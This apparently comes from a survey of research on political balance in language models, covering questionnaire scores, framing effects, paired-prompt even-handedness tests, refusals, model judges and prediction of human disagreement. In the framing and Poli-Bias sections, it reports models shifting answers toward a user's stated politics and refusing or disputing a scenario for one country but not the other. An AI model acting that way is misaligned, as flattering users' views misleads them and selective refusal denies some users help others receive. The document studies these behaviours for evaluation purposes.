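A model that can argue for either side is hard to trust as a personal adviser, but developers want this ability in politics so that users on opposing sides get equally good help. This even-handedness is one kind of political balance. People also call a model balanced when its own answers put it near the political centre, or when its replies mention all the main views. A model can have one of these properties without the others.

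A model can have a centrist political position without being even-handed. Suppose a model's questionnaire answers support a carbon tax, which counts as left-wing, and welfare cuts, which count as right-wing, so its average score is in the centre. When a user asks it to argue for the carbon tax, it writes five careful paragraphs, but when another user asks it to argue against the tax, it writes three bullet points and a warning about the climate.

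Now suppose the developer corrects this, so that the two essays are equally good. A user then asks a neutral question, and the reply gives equal space to economists who favour the tax and manufacturers who oppose it. It leaves out people who would accept the tax only if the government returned the money to households, and people who would rather ban coal. The model is now even-handed, but it covers only some of the views people hold.

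### Position on the political compass

Much of the evidence on position comes from the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire from 2001. It has 62 statements, each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. The answers produce two scores between −10 and +10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Several studies have placed language models in the left-libertarian quadrant. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested how far such results depend on how researchers give the test in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They used four sizes of Gemma 3 and four of Qwen 3, and sampled 300 combinations of language, instruction, answer format, option order and other details.

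Researchers submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website to find out how it turns answers into scores. They found that 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither. A model that ignores the statements and always picks the first option would score +4.36 on the social axis and look authoritarian. If researchers also reverse the options and answer labels and average over all the versions, the same model scores zero on both axes and looks like a centrist.

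Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, landed close to the centre, but only half of its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction, which is what random guessing would produce. This suggests that its score reflects a failure to respond to the statements rather than moderate views.

Milder answers can also move a model's score toward the centre without changing which side it takes. When told to answer as a centrist, Gemma 3 27B gave "strongly" answers to 21% of the economic statements, down from 61%. But 64% of its answers still leaned left, compared with 71% before.

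The larger models leaned left-libertarian by default, on average across all the versions. A single run is a poor measure of this lean, because changing the language alone often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The centre of the compass also isn't the average opinion of any country, so even an accurate score doesn't show whether a model is to the left of its users.

### Qwen with thinking on and off

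In a further English-only experiment, each model wrote a free answer to a statement and then chose the option that matched it. Debevc and colleagues ran the four Qwen models with thinking on and off, telling them to answer from one of five political viewpoints or giving them no viewpoint, which makes 24 comparisons. The table shows what changed when thinking was on. "Spread" is how much the scores varied across versions of the prompt.

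| Measure | Change with thinking on |
|---|---|
| Spread of social scores | Smaller in 24 of 24 comparisons (median ratio 0.56) |
| Spread of economic scores | Smaller in 16 of 24 (median ratio 0.85) |
| Area of the cluster of scores | Smaller in 24 of 24 (median ratio 0.51) |
| Average economic score | 0.33 points further left (95% interval 0.18 to 0.56) |
| Average social score | 0.20 points more libertarian (interval includes zero) |

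With thinking on, the scores depended less on how the researchers worded the prompt. The clusters also moved, so thinking changed the measured position as well as making the measurement more precise. The shift was only 0.33 points on a 20-point scale, less than a change of language often produces. The interval comes from resampling only four models. The average also seems to include the runs with assigned viewpoints, so it only partly measures the models' default positions.

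Debevc and colleagues do not claim that reasoning caused either change. They ran each mode with its recommended settings, which differ in temperature, token budget and top-p, which limits each draw to the most probable tokens. Different sampling settings alone could tighten a cluster. The researchers recommend repeating the experiment with the same prompts and settings in both modes.

The "off" condition still involves some reasoning. The model writes a free answer before it chooses an option, and Lei and colleagues found that open-ended formats usually bring out visible reasoning even with thinking disabled. So the experiment probably compares more reasoning with less. A rough comparison with direct multiple choice, where the model writes nothing first, gave larger gaps, with thinking-on scores 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian. But only 12 prompt versions per model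 matched across the two experiments.

### Arguing both sides before taking one

Scores don't show what a model considers before it takes a position. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) took eight models through 20 political scenarios, such as a dispute over the minimum wage, in four stages of rising pressure. At each stage, the model wrote its thoughts and feelings under "Thinking" and then its decision under "Response". Both parts belong to the ordinary reply, so this is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, not a thinking mode.

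In the "Thinking" part, most models argued both sides and settled on a compromise. Grok was the main exception, and Gemini sometimes was too. In the "Response" part, the models often focused more on how to communicate their position than on the political decision. Khetan and Khetan describe this pattern from reading the replies and give no counts.

The models usually committed to a stance even after arguing both sides. Judge models rated their commitment at 4.47 out of 5 on average during the role-play, compared with 3.08 for direct political questions. The scenarios explain at least some of this increase, because they prompt the models to say which loyalty "carries more weight" and what is non-negotiable. Keeping the scenarios but removing the "Thinking" part could show whether writing out both sides affects commitment.

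The benchmark's political score is harder to use, because it counts weighing both sides as a left-wing trait. One of the ten traits in the score, "nuanced pragmatism", means balancing competing values and counts toward the left, while "moral certainty" counts toward the right. A reply that the researchers wrote to be balanced therefore scored 15.5 points to the left, on a scale from −100 to 100. If reasoning made a model more careful, the model would be scored as more left-wing.

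### Loaded words and loaded premises

If a model's answers depend on a questionnaire's wording, they may not reflect much of a political position. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They wrote each question in two versions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The models answered on a five-point scale or in free text, and three judge models placed the free-text answers on the same scale.

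On average, the two wordings moved the answers 0.74 points apart, each toward the side that uses the term. The table shows how often changing the wording reversed which side a model supported.

| Models | Multiple choice | Free text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna gave opposite answers in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 0.9% or less. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept that the paired terms don't mean exactly the same thing. "Illegal" adds a claim about the law, so someone might reasonably answer a question about illegal immigrants differently. For most topics, though, it is hard to see why a change of term should reverse a view about policy.

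They also tested opposing premises, such as the claim that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy. These moved answers 1.14 points apart on average. In the multiple-choice version, part of this effect may come from a habit of agreeing, because the models rated separate statements for each side, and a model that agreed with all of them would show a large effect. A model can consistently agree that immigration strains services and that it helps the economy, because both can be true.

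Models also shifted their answers toward the user's stated politics. The gap between answers to a liberal user and a conservative user ranged from 0.83 to 1.48 points for the open-weight models in this test, and was 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. A model could therefore average near the centre by giving users answers they already agree with.

The results support much of the case against forced-choice questionnaires. Contested terms had a larger effect in multiple choice for nine of the ten models, and the open-weight models' multiple-choice and matching free-text answers fell on the same side only 70.6% of the time. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) also objects that such tests cover only a small part of everyday use. But free-text results depend on which judge model scores them. For the open-weight models, the reversal rate in free text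 ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% across judges. Questionnaires are also cheap and easy to repeat, which matters for an experiment that needs hundreds of versions of each question.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI tests how a model responds to political prompts, not only which views it agrees with. The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from a neutral question to emotionally charged ones from the left and the right. GPT-5 thinking grades the responses for five kinds of bias. The table illustrates these with a user who writes angrily that a carbon tax robs working families.

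| Kind of bias | Example |
|---|---|
| User invalidation: dismissing the user's viewpoint | Putting "robs" in scare quotes |
| User escalation: amplifying the user's stance | Calling the tax a war on ordinary people |
| Personal political expression: giving opinions as the model's own | "I think this tax is a mistake" |
| Asymmetric coverage: leaving out legitimate views | Discussing costs but no benefits |
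| Political refusal: declining without a valid reason | "I can't discuss tax policy" |

For each kind of problem, the grader lists the examples it finds and gives a score. It then gives a final score between 0 and 1, where lower means less biased. OpenAI's own reference replies score above 0, so zero isn't a realistic target. When bias appeared, it was mostly personal opinion, asymmetric coverage or escalation. Charged prompts from the left produced more bias than those from the right.

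OpenAI reports "worst-case" scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Second-hand reports put GPT-5 instant at 0.080 and GPT-5 thinking at 0.076. The text of the announcement doesn't confirm those figures, though they are roughly what a 30% reduction would give.

These results don't show a consistent benefit from reasoning. Among the older models, the reasoning model o3 scored worse than the direct-answer model GPT-4o. If the second-hand figures are right, GPT-5 thinking was better than GPT-5 instant by only 0.004, far less than the difference between generations. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning, because o3 and GPT-4o had different training and the two GPT-5 models may have too. Other changes in training probably mattered more than whether the model reasoned first.

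OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of replies showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is little help in judging how biased the political ones are.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

An even-handed model treats opposing requests alike. A single reply can't show this, so Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health policy. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both replies and judges whether they match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records whether each reply acknowledges the other side and whether the model refuses.

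| Model | Thinking | Own system prompt | Even-handed | Acknowledges opposing views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Lowest setting | No | 97% | 31% or less |
| Grok 4 | On | Yes | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Off | Yes | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Off | Yes | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | Low | No | 89% | 31% or less |
| Llama 4 Maverick | None | Yes | 66% | 31% |

The table can't support a ranking of reasoning models against direct-answer models, because the settings differ too much. The two Claude models ran without thinking and scored about the same as Grok 4, which ran with it. The Claude models also had a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini did not. Anthropic says system prompts can appreciably change the results.

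Anthropic's comparison of its Claude models with extended thinking on and off is better evidence. Thinking did not significantly improve the results, but the scores were 94% and 95%, which left little room for improvement. A model like Llama 4, which scored 66%, would be more informative to test if it had a thinking mode.

The test's design also limits what reasoning could do. Each prompt in a pair goes to the model separately, so a model that reasons about an essay for one party can't compare it with its essay for the other. It could still reason about how it would answer the opposite request, and a useful follow-up would be to check reasoning traces for this.

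### Refusing only one side

An average score can hide a simple kind of unequal treatment, in which the model helps one side and refuses to help the other. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in international conflicts. Each prompt describes one country violating international law against another, and a second version swaps the two countries. The model has to classify the act legally, rate its severity, or defend one of the countries. Of the 32 pairs of countries, 16 are in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, and 16 are controls that are either fictional or on good terms.

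A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the inconsistency between the two replies from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions (framing, severity, argument, legal standards and attribution of responsibility), for a maximum of 15. All seven models were less consistent about countries in conflict or tension than about the controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. Ordinary variation makes up much of the total score. The average was 2.54 points when the researchers reworded only the first line of a prompt and left the countries unchanged, and 3.78 when they swapped the countries in the same scenarios.

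The models differed most in how they declined. A premise rejection is a reply that disputes the scenario, for example by stating that the events never happened. The table covers the countries in conflict or tension.

| Model | Replies that refuse fully | Pairs with a refusal for one country only | Pairs with a premise rejection for one country only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 22.2% | 18.0% | 22.3% |
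| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10.6% | 12.2% | 14.2% |
| Three other models | 0.7% or less | 1.3% or less | 1.5% or less |

The first three models refused about equally often, but Qwen3.5-122B was far more likely to refuse for one country and not the other, so the overall refusal rate is a poor measure of fairness. Excluding pairs with any premise rejection lowered Qwen3.5-122B's inconsistency score from 4.96 to 3.27. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score, 2.87, partly because it refused both versions of the same scenario. A low score does not show that a model is useful, since a model that refused everything would also be perfectly even-handed.

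Abboud and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could and set it to low elsewhere, so their results don't show how a thinking mode would change the answers. A model that reasons might notice that a scenario is hypothetical and answer both versions, or it might recall more facts about the real countries and dispute one version more often.

### Models that grade models

OpenAI and Anthropic each used a model to grade its own answers, GPT-5 thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5 respectively. The developers also chose what to measure, and it closely matches what they train for. Anthropic has trained Claude to discuss politics without taking partisan stances, and OpenAI built its evaluation to train models as well as test them. A good score shows that a developer came close to its own target, but critics may doubt that the target is right.

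Anthropic responds to the worry about grading by noting that other judges give similar results. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of individual judgments of even-handedness, and the scores they gave to the models correlated at 0.86. The correlation was 0.76 for acknowledging opposing views and 0.82 for refusals. This is good evidence that the ranking is not a quirk of one grader.

However, a high correlation does not mean that two judges give similar scores. If one judge gave every model ten points more than the other, the correlation would still be perfect. In *Poli-Bias*, a second judge, GLM-4.7, ranked the models almost exactly as Claude did but rated each one 1.52 to 2.17 points more inconsistent. Six models is also a very small sample, and Llama 4 scored so far below the rest that any two judges that both placed it there would show a strong correlation. Rankings are therefore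 more trustworthy than the scores themselves, and a claim such as "95% even-handed" depends heavily on the grader.

Judges can also agree because they share a mistake. The three judge models in *PoliticsBench* agreed closely, yet on average they placed the balanced reply left of centre. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different companies made many of the same errors when acting as judges. Anthropic notes that human graders agreed on only 85% of pairs in a similar test, which makes the models more consistent than people. But that doesn't show the models are more accurate, and the human disagreement may reflect real differences over what counts as fair.

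Comparing judge models with people is a better check. In *Poli-Bias*, two people scored 50 pairs of replies without seeing the judges' scores. On the half drawn at random, Claude's agreement with them was 0.69, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 between the two people. On the half chosen because the judge models disagreed, where a second opinion would matter most, Claude's agreement with the people fell to 0.24, while the two people's agreement with each other was still 0.67.

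Abboud and colleagues also hid the countries' names from the judge. The scores hardly changed, which suggests that Claude was responding to the replies rather than the names. Its judgments about who benefited changed more. Among the Iran–Israel pairs where one side had an advantage, Claude found that Israel came out better in 87% with the names visible and 64% with them hidden. Each figure rests on about 30 pairs, and the judge may have been using relevant knowledge about the two countries. Still, model judges seem better at detecting unequal treatment than at identifying who benefits from it.

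### Coverage of the views people hold

Anthropic's results show that a model can be even-handed without often acknowledging opposing views, because two one-sided replies can be even with each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness but was among the models that acknowledged opposing views least often. Llama 4 had by far the lowest score for even-handedness, yet acknowledged opposing views about as often as Grok 4. Low rates of acknowledgement aren't always a fault, because many of the prompts ask for a persuasive essay or a story, and a user who wants the case for a policy may not want it full of caveats.

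Acknowledging "the other side" also assumes that there are two sides. OvertonBench, named after Overton pluralism, instead computes the share of viewpoint groups that feel represented by a model's reply:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of groups that feel represented}}{\text{number of groups}}$$

Suppose a survey on the carbon tax finds four groups. Thirty per cent support the tax, 25% would support it if households got the money back, 35% oppose it because of the cost, and 10% want to ban coal instead. A reply that sets supporters against opponents represents two of the four groups, so its coverage is 0.5. If groups were weighted by size, the same reply would score 0.65. Counting groups equally protects small minorities, but it also makes the score depend on how finely the researchers divide opinion. If they split the opponents into those worried about fuel bills and those worried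 about jobs, the same reply might represent two or three groups out of five.

A reasoning phase could plausibly improve coverage, because it gives a model space to list the views before it writes, but the evidence so far is limited. In Anthropic's test, Grok 4 with thinking on acknowledged opposing views no more often than the Claude models did with thinking off. In *PoliticsBench*, most models argued both sides while "thinking" and then concentrated on communicating a position, so users may never see a view that the model considered. A fair test would compare one model with thinking on and off and keep the replies equally long, since a longer reply has room for more views even without reasoning.

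### When the evidence favours one side

All of these measures reward some form of equal treatment, and critics object that this encourages false balance. For example, a reply that gives equal space and confidence to both sides on whether vaccines cause autism misinforms the reader.

Defenders of balance start from the user's independence. Anthropic argues that a model fails to help people form their own judgments if it makes a more persuasive case for one side. Another worry is scale, because one model answers a very large number of people and its mistakes would all point the same way, whereas readers can buy another newspaper if theirs misjudges the evidence.

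The two camps disagree less about principle than about who decides which questions have an answer. Anthropic asks Claude to be accurate on every topic and to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as bias only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, so both companies accept that some questions have an answer. A developer can create false balance by treating too many questions as open, or present its own politics as fact by treating too many as settled.

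One rule for how balanced a reply should be works badly for a whole topic, because a topic can include questions of both fact and value. Whether carbon emissions warm the planet is a factual question, and a reply can be one-sided about it. How much a carbon tax would reduce emissions is also factual, but the evidence leaves a range of answers. Whether people today should pay to benefit people in the future is a question of values, so balance is appropriate. Separating these questions settles some cases, but people still disagree about how strong the evidence is, and a reply has to choose which facts to put first.

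The scoring methods don't make these distinctions. Anthropic's grader checks whether the evidence in both replies is similarly strong, so an honest model could lose points on a topic where one side has much better evidence. A coverage score based on whether groups feel represented has the same weakness. People who deny that the climate is warming will probably feel represented only if the reply treats their claim as a serious possibility. Overton pluralism in its original form avoids this by counting only reasonable views, but somebody has to decide which ones are reasonable.

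*Poli-Bias* reports an example of accuracy conflicting with equal treatment. In one scenario, a country's air force drops a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building. Qwen3.5-397B began with the legal analysis when the attacker was Saudi Arabia, but when it was Yemen, the model first stated that Yemen's forces lack the capacity for such an attack. It reached the same legal conclusion in both cases. The judge counted the remark about Yemen's capacity as unequal treatment, even though it may well be true.

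Such corrections explain part of the unequal treatment. An instruction to accept the stated facts lowered the inconsistency scores of both Qwen models and MiniMax-M2.7. Moving the scenario from 2028 to 2023, a year the training data covers, raised the inconsistency scores of Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.7. Across models and experiments, the change in the score correlated strongly with the change in one-sided premise rejections (r = 0.90).

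Abboud and colleagues argue that the disparity is harmful even when the model is accurate, because two users who ask about the same act get different analyses. This is convincing for a hypothetical legal exercise, where telling the model to accept the premise is a reasonable remedy. It would be a bad remedy for a user who believes that the events took place. An experiment on whether reasoning helps would have to run the same pairs with thinking on and off. It would also have to check whether each one-sided correction is true, because otherwise a model that became more accurate could look more biased.

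## Predicting how far people disagree

A model can cover the range of views on a question only if it recognises that people disagree about it. Researchers test this by showing a model an item that several people have labelled, such as a social media post that some call hate speech and others don't, and asking what share of people chose each label. Unlike a contested question, this task has a correct answer, because researchers can count the labels. A reasoning phase could help if the model uses it to work out how different people would read the post. It could also hurt if the model uses it to choose a label itself and then assumes that everyone else chose the same one.

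### Measuring a predicted split

Ni and colleagues score predictions in two ways. If $p_d$ is the share of people who say yes to item $d$, their disagreement is the variance $p_d(1-p_d)$, which is 0.25 when they split evenly and 0 when they all agree. The variance correlation compares this with the variance implied by the model's predicted share $\hat p_d$:

$$\text{VarCorr} = \text{Corr}\big(p_d(1-p_d),\ \hat p_d(1-\hat p_d)\big)$$

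A high value means the model can identify which items divide people. The second measure is the same average gap as before, $|p_d - \hat p_d|$, but with the model's predicted share in place of the share of its own answers.

The table applies both measures to three items and three imaginary models.

| | People who say yes | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
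| Item 2 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Item 3 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **Average gap** | | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| **Variance correlation** | | 0.55 | almost 1 | 1 |

Models A and B both predict the majority correctly on items 2 and 3, and item 1 has no majority. A benchmark that scored only majority answers would rate them equally, even though A predicts near-unanimity on all three items. Model C predicts exactly how evenly people split on each item but predicts the wrong majority on items 2 and 3, an error that shows up only in the gap.

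### Reasoning models and their direct-answer counterparts

Ni and colleagues compared an RLHF model that answers directly, the same model with a chain-of-thought prompt, and a reasoning model (which they call an "RLVR model") built from the same base model. They tested each approach at five model sizes, with and without five worked examples in the prompt, and with either verbalized or sampled distributions. This makes 60 settings, although they skipped sampling for the largest models because of the cost.

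The data come from three collections. The Gab Hate Corpus contains social media posts labelled for hate speech, and HelpSteer2 contains people's preferences between chatbot replies. GoEmotions contains 58,000 Reddit comments, with 28 emotion categories and a record of each annotator's labels (*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, 2026). Ni and colleagues turned GoEmotions into three yes/no tasks (positive, negative and ambiguous emotion), giving five datasets in all. They drew 1,000 random items and 200 high-disagreement items from each dataset. In the high-disagreement items, at least two annotators dissented and the minority's share was between a third and a half.

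Annotators for these datasets were not asked for moral or political opinions. Labeling hate speech comes closest, because whether a post degrades a group depends partly on the reader's values. But people who disagree about whether a comment expresses joy are disagreeing about what the text means rather than about values. Results from opinion surveys are more relevant to contested moral and political questions.

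Verbalized distributions were closer to the human shares than sampled ones in 98.3% of comparisons on high-disagreement items. Much of this difference comes from the sampling prompt, which was to give the label most annotators would choose. A model that always identifies the majority label gives the same answer in every run, so it appears to predict unanimity. The main results therefore use verbalized distributions. The table shows the average gap across the five model sizes and five datasets, where lower is better.

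| Items | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought prompt | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no examples | 0.254 | 0.235 | 0.228 |
| Random, with examples | 0.263 | 0.243 | 0.233 |
| High disagreement, no examples | 0.260 | 0.211 | 0.246 |
| High disagreement, with examples | 0.243 | 0.238 | 0.264 |

On high-disagreement items, the reasoning models outperformed RLHF models in only 18% of 50 comparisons, while chain-of-thought prompting beat direct answers in 70% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues conclude that RLVR-style reasoning makes models significantly worse at predicting disagreement when people disagree strongly.

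The 18% makes the reasoning models look worse than they were. The model-by-model results show that a reasoning model was counted as winning only when it beat the RLHF model both with and without chain-of-thought prompting. If the three approaches were equally good, each would come first about a third of the time. The reasoning models had the smaller gap in 25 of 50 comparisons with direct answers, but in only 11 with chain-of-thought prompting.

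On random items, the reasoning models beat direct answers in 40 of 50 comparisons and chain-of-thought prompting in 31. On divisive items, they did about as well as direct answers but worse than ordinary models with chain-of-thought prompting.

The experiment also slightly disadvantaged the reasoning models. They ran at a temperature of 0.6 when stating shares, while the smaller RLHF models ran at 0, so the reasoning models' predictions were noisier. Averaging several runs per item would remove most of this noise.

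Making the reasoning models think longer rarely helped. Ni and colleagues replaced the marker that ends the reasoning trace with the word "Wait", which made the model keep reasoning. On high-disagreement items, the longer traces gave smaller gaps in 60% of comparisons after one extension and 57.5% after two, but neither result was statistically significant.

### What the high-disagreement items reward

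A program that predicted 50% for every item would do very well on the high-disagreement set without using any information about the items. The minority's share in that set is always at least a third, so the program's gap could never exceed 0.167, which is lower than every average in the table. The random set includes many items on which people agreed, so confident predictions score better there.

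A constant prediction can't score well on the variance correlation, because it has no variance to correlate. The three approaches were nearly equal on this measure. Without examples, the average correlation was 0.22 for direct answers and 0.24 for both chain-of-thought prompting and the reasoning models. These correlations are low, so none of the three was good at identifying which items divide people.

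Small panels of annotators also limit how well any model can do. Ni and colleagues kept items with at least four labels, and one dissenter among five people changes the share by 0.2. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call a post hateful. A model that predicted 60% would still miss the share in a random panel of five by 0.17 on average. Some high-disagreement items probably also divided their panels by chance, and a new panel might largely agree on them. A model that predicted agreement on those items would score worse, even though its prediction was correct for the wider population.

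Yet much of the disagreement is predictable. Ni and colleagues trained two small language models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, to predict the human shares, using 1,250 to 2,000 items per collection. ModernBERT had a smaller gap than the best large model on all three emotion tasks, for both random and high-disagreement items. DeBERTa did too, except on high-disagreement items about negative emotion. On high-disagreement chatbot preferences, ModernBERT's gap was 0.094, compared with 0.180 for the best large model without examples. The small models may have gained some of this advantage by learning how often people split in each dataset, which the large models had little chance to learn from five examples.

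### Forty posts on which the models differed

To find out why the reasoning models did worse, Ni and colleagues read 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its RLHF counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, made very different predictions. People disagreed a lot about half of these items and largely agreed on the other half. In 85% of cases, R1 focused on the annotation guideline and assumed that everyone would apply it the same way, while V3 considered how people from different backgrounds might react. Both models had the same instruction to consider cultural and social context.

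One post accused technology companies of meeting in secret to steal an election for "the left". R1 reasoned that the left isn't a protected group under the guideline, so the post wasn't hate speech. V3 predicted more disagreement than R1 did, reasoning that people on the left might find the post offensive.

V3's approach wasn't always more accurate. For a post that read "DEFEND EUROPA", V3 predicted that 60% of annotators would see hate speech and R1 predicted 30%, but none did. V3 also tended to give higher scores to posts with capital letters or exclamation marks, and lower scores to hateful posts that avoided vulgar language. R1 made errors too, such as predicting too much hate speech in posts that opposed abortion or expressed patriotism.

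V3 predicted a more even split than R1 in 35 of the 40 cases. Ni and colleagues accept that this helps explain why RLHF models do better on high-disagreement items and reasoning models do better on random ones. The sample can't show how often the models reason in these ways, because it includes only items on which their predictions diverged. It also covers just one pair of models.

### Whether RLVR suppresses disagreement

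Ni and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that RLVR itself may be responsible. In full, the argument is:

1. RLVR pays for one correct answer and gives nothing for a reasonable alternative.
2. A model trained this way learns to put most of its probability on one answer.
3. This habit carries over to subjective tasks, so the model underestimates how much people disagree.

The first premise is true of RLVR. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a preliminary model, R1-Zero, that was rewarded only for correct answers and the required format. But most of the "RLVR models" in the experiment did not go through this training. The four smaller ones are distilled. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) confirms that DeepSeek trained them on R1's outputs (about 800,000 samples for the Qwen versions) instead of running reinforcement learning on them.

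R1 itself was trained with both RLVR and preference training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the last 400 steps of R1's final reinforcement-learning stage added rewards from models of human preferences. DeepSeek trained one of these reward models on 66,000 pairs of replies to judge helpfulness, and another to judge safety.

In the smallest pair, the labels are nearly reversed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused to classify hate speech, so Ni and colleagues used Tülu 3.1 8B as the "RLHF model" instead. The name RLVR comes from the Tülu 3 recipe, and the model's documentation, Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3.1 8B*, describes a final reinforcement-learning stage with no reward model, so the "RLHF model" had itself been trained with RLVR, while the "RLVR model" had only imitated a model trained that way.

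The poor predictions on high-disagreement items come almost entirely from the distilled models, which never had RLVR. They beat both versions of their counterparts in only 4 of 40 comparisons, while R1, which did have RLVR, beat both versions of V3 in 5 of 10. If RLVR caused the problem, R1 should show it most clearly. However, ten comparisons are few, and R1 won two of its five by just 0.001. R1 is also much larger than the distilled models, and its preference training may have offset some harm from RLVR. The distilled models might have learned from R1's traces to settle on one answer, but then R1 should do the same.

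The evidence for the second premise is also mixed. If reasoning models concentrated more on one answer, their repeated answers should be more uniform, and so usually further from the human split on a divisive item. But in the sampled results for high-disagreement items, reasoning models were closer to the human split than direct answers in 34 of 40 comparisons, and closer than chain-of-thought prompting in 28. They may have varied more between runs because each run produces a new reasoning trace. They may also have picked the majority label more often, which would reduce the gap without making their answers more varied.

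A model can take a firm side and still predict how other people split, but the third premise treats these two abilities as one. Ni and colleagues draw the same distinction when they discuss earlier evidence that reasoning models are better at judging their confidence in their own answers. RLVR would cause the poor predictions only if the model also used its own verdict to predict what other people think. The 40 posts suggest that R1 does something like this with annotation guidelines, but they don't show that it learned to do so from RLVR.

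A direct test would compare one model just before and just after its RLVR stage, with the same prompts and settings. Tülu would suit this because Ai2 names the exact model that the final stage started from. The test would isolate the effect of the reward, but not the effect of writing very long traces. If RLVR proved harmful, a developer could try rewarding accurate predictions of the share of people who give each answer, since a program can check those too.

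### Putting one model's trace into another

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, separated the effect of a trace's text from the effect of the model that reads it. They tested seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI, a three-part benchmark with 100 human labels per item. With that many labels, the share of people choosing each answer is far less noisy than with panels of four or five. In two parts, MNLI and SNLI, annotators judged whether the first of two sentences supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, αNLI, they chose which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations.

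Rather than asking the models how people would answer, the researchers recorded the probability that a model assigned to each option as the first token of its own answer. They did this before any reasoning and again after a full reasoning trace. They then used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match, to compare these probabilities with the share of people who chose each option.

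Reasoning usually brought the models' probabilities slightly closer to the shares of people who chose each answer. The divergence between the two fell in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, and both exceptions were Seed-OSS. On SNLI, the average divergence fell from 0.134 to 0.121. Accuracy, which scores only the top answer, rose for every model on SNLI and αNLI but fell for five of the seven on MNLI. Reasoning can therefore improve a model's match with the spread of human answers while making its top answer less accurate.

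Chen and colleagues next gave each model the traces the others had written. They used analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in results was explained by which model wrote the trace and how much by which model read it. The table omits the variation that neither factor explains alone.

| Dataset | Accuracy: trace / reader | Divergence from people: trace / reader |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 99.5% / 0.1% | 8.7% / 83.3% |
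| SNLI | 98.6% / 0.2% | 22.2% / 67.7% |
| αNLI | 99.4% / 0.1% | 15.2% / 76.9% |

Models that read the same trace almost always reached the same accuracy, but their probabilities differed. Chen and colleagues attribute the top answer to the trace and the rest of the distribution to the model's prior, the tendencies it has from training. In their summary, they put the prior's share at over 80%, but for the divergence that figure holds only on MNLI.

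These percentages measure shares of the variation between combinations of trace and reader, not the total effect of reasoning. If every trace improved every model by the same amount, the trace would explain none of the variation in divergence, even though reasoning had helped every model. Something close to this happened, since nearly every combination moved closer to the human shares. The results therefore show that it matters little which model wrote the trace, not that traces have no effect on the distribution.

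Traces may control the top answer so strongly because they often end by stating a conclusion, which the reader can copy. They rarely add anything like "about a third of people would disagree", so the reader has little to copy for the other options. The timing of the effect fits this explanation. Chen and colleagues cut each trace into ten parts and asked for an answer after each one. On MNLI, the trace explained 18.4% of the variation in accuracy after seven parts, 65.2% after nine and 99.5% at the end. The researchers offer the same explanation but did not test traces with the conclusion removed.

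The method also leaves out variation between traces, because it measures the model's probabilities after a single trace. If the model runs again, it may write a different trace and reach a different conclusion. A user who asked the same question many times would see this variation as well as the variation in answers that follow the same trace.

### Longer traces where people vary more

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) compares repeated answers from reasoning models with answers from many people. Its dataset, ProbCOPA, has 210 pairs of everyday statements, such as "A drought occurred in the region" and "The crops perished". For each pair, between 25 and 30 people rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the second statement was given the first. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-R1, rated every pair 30 times.

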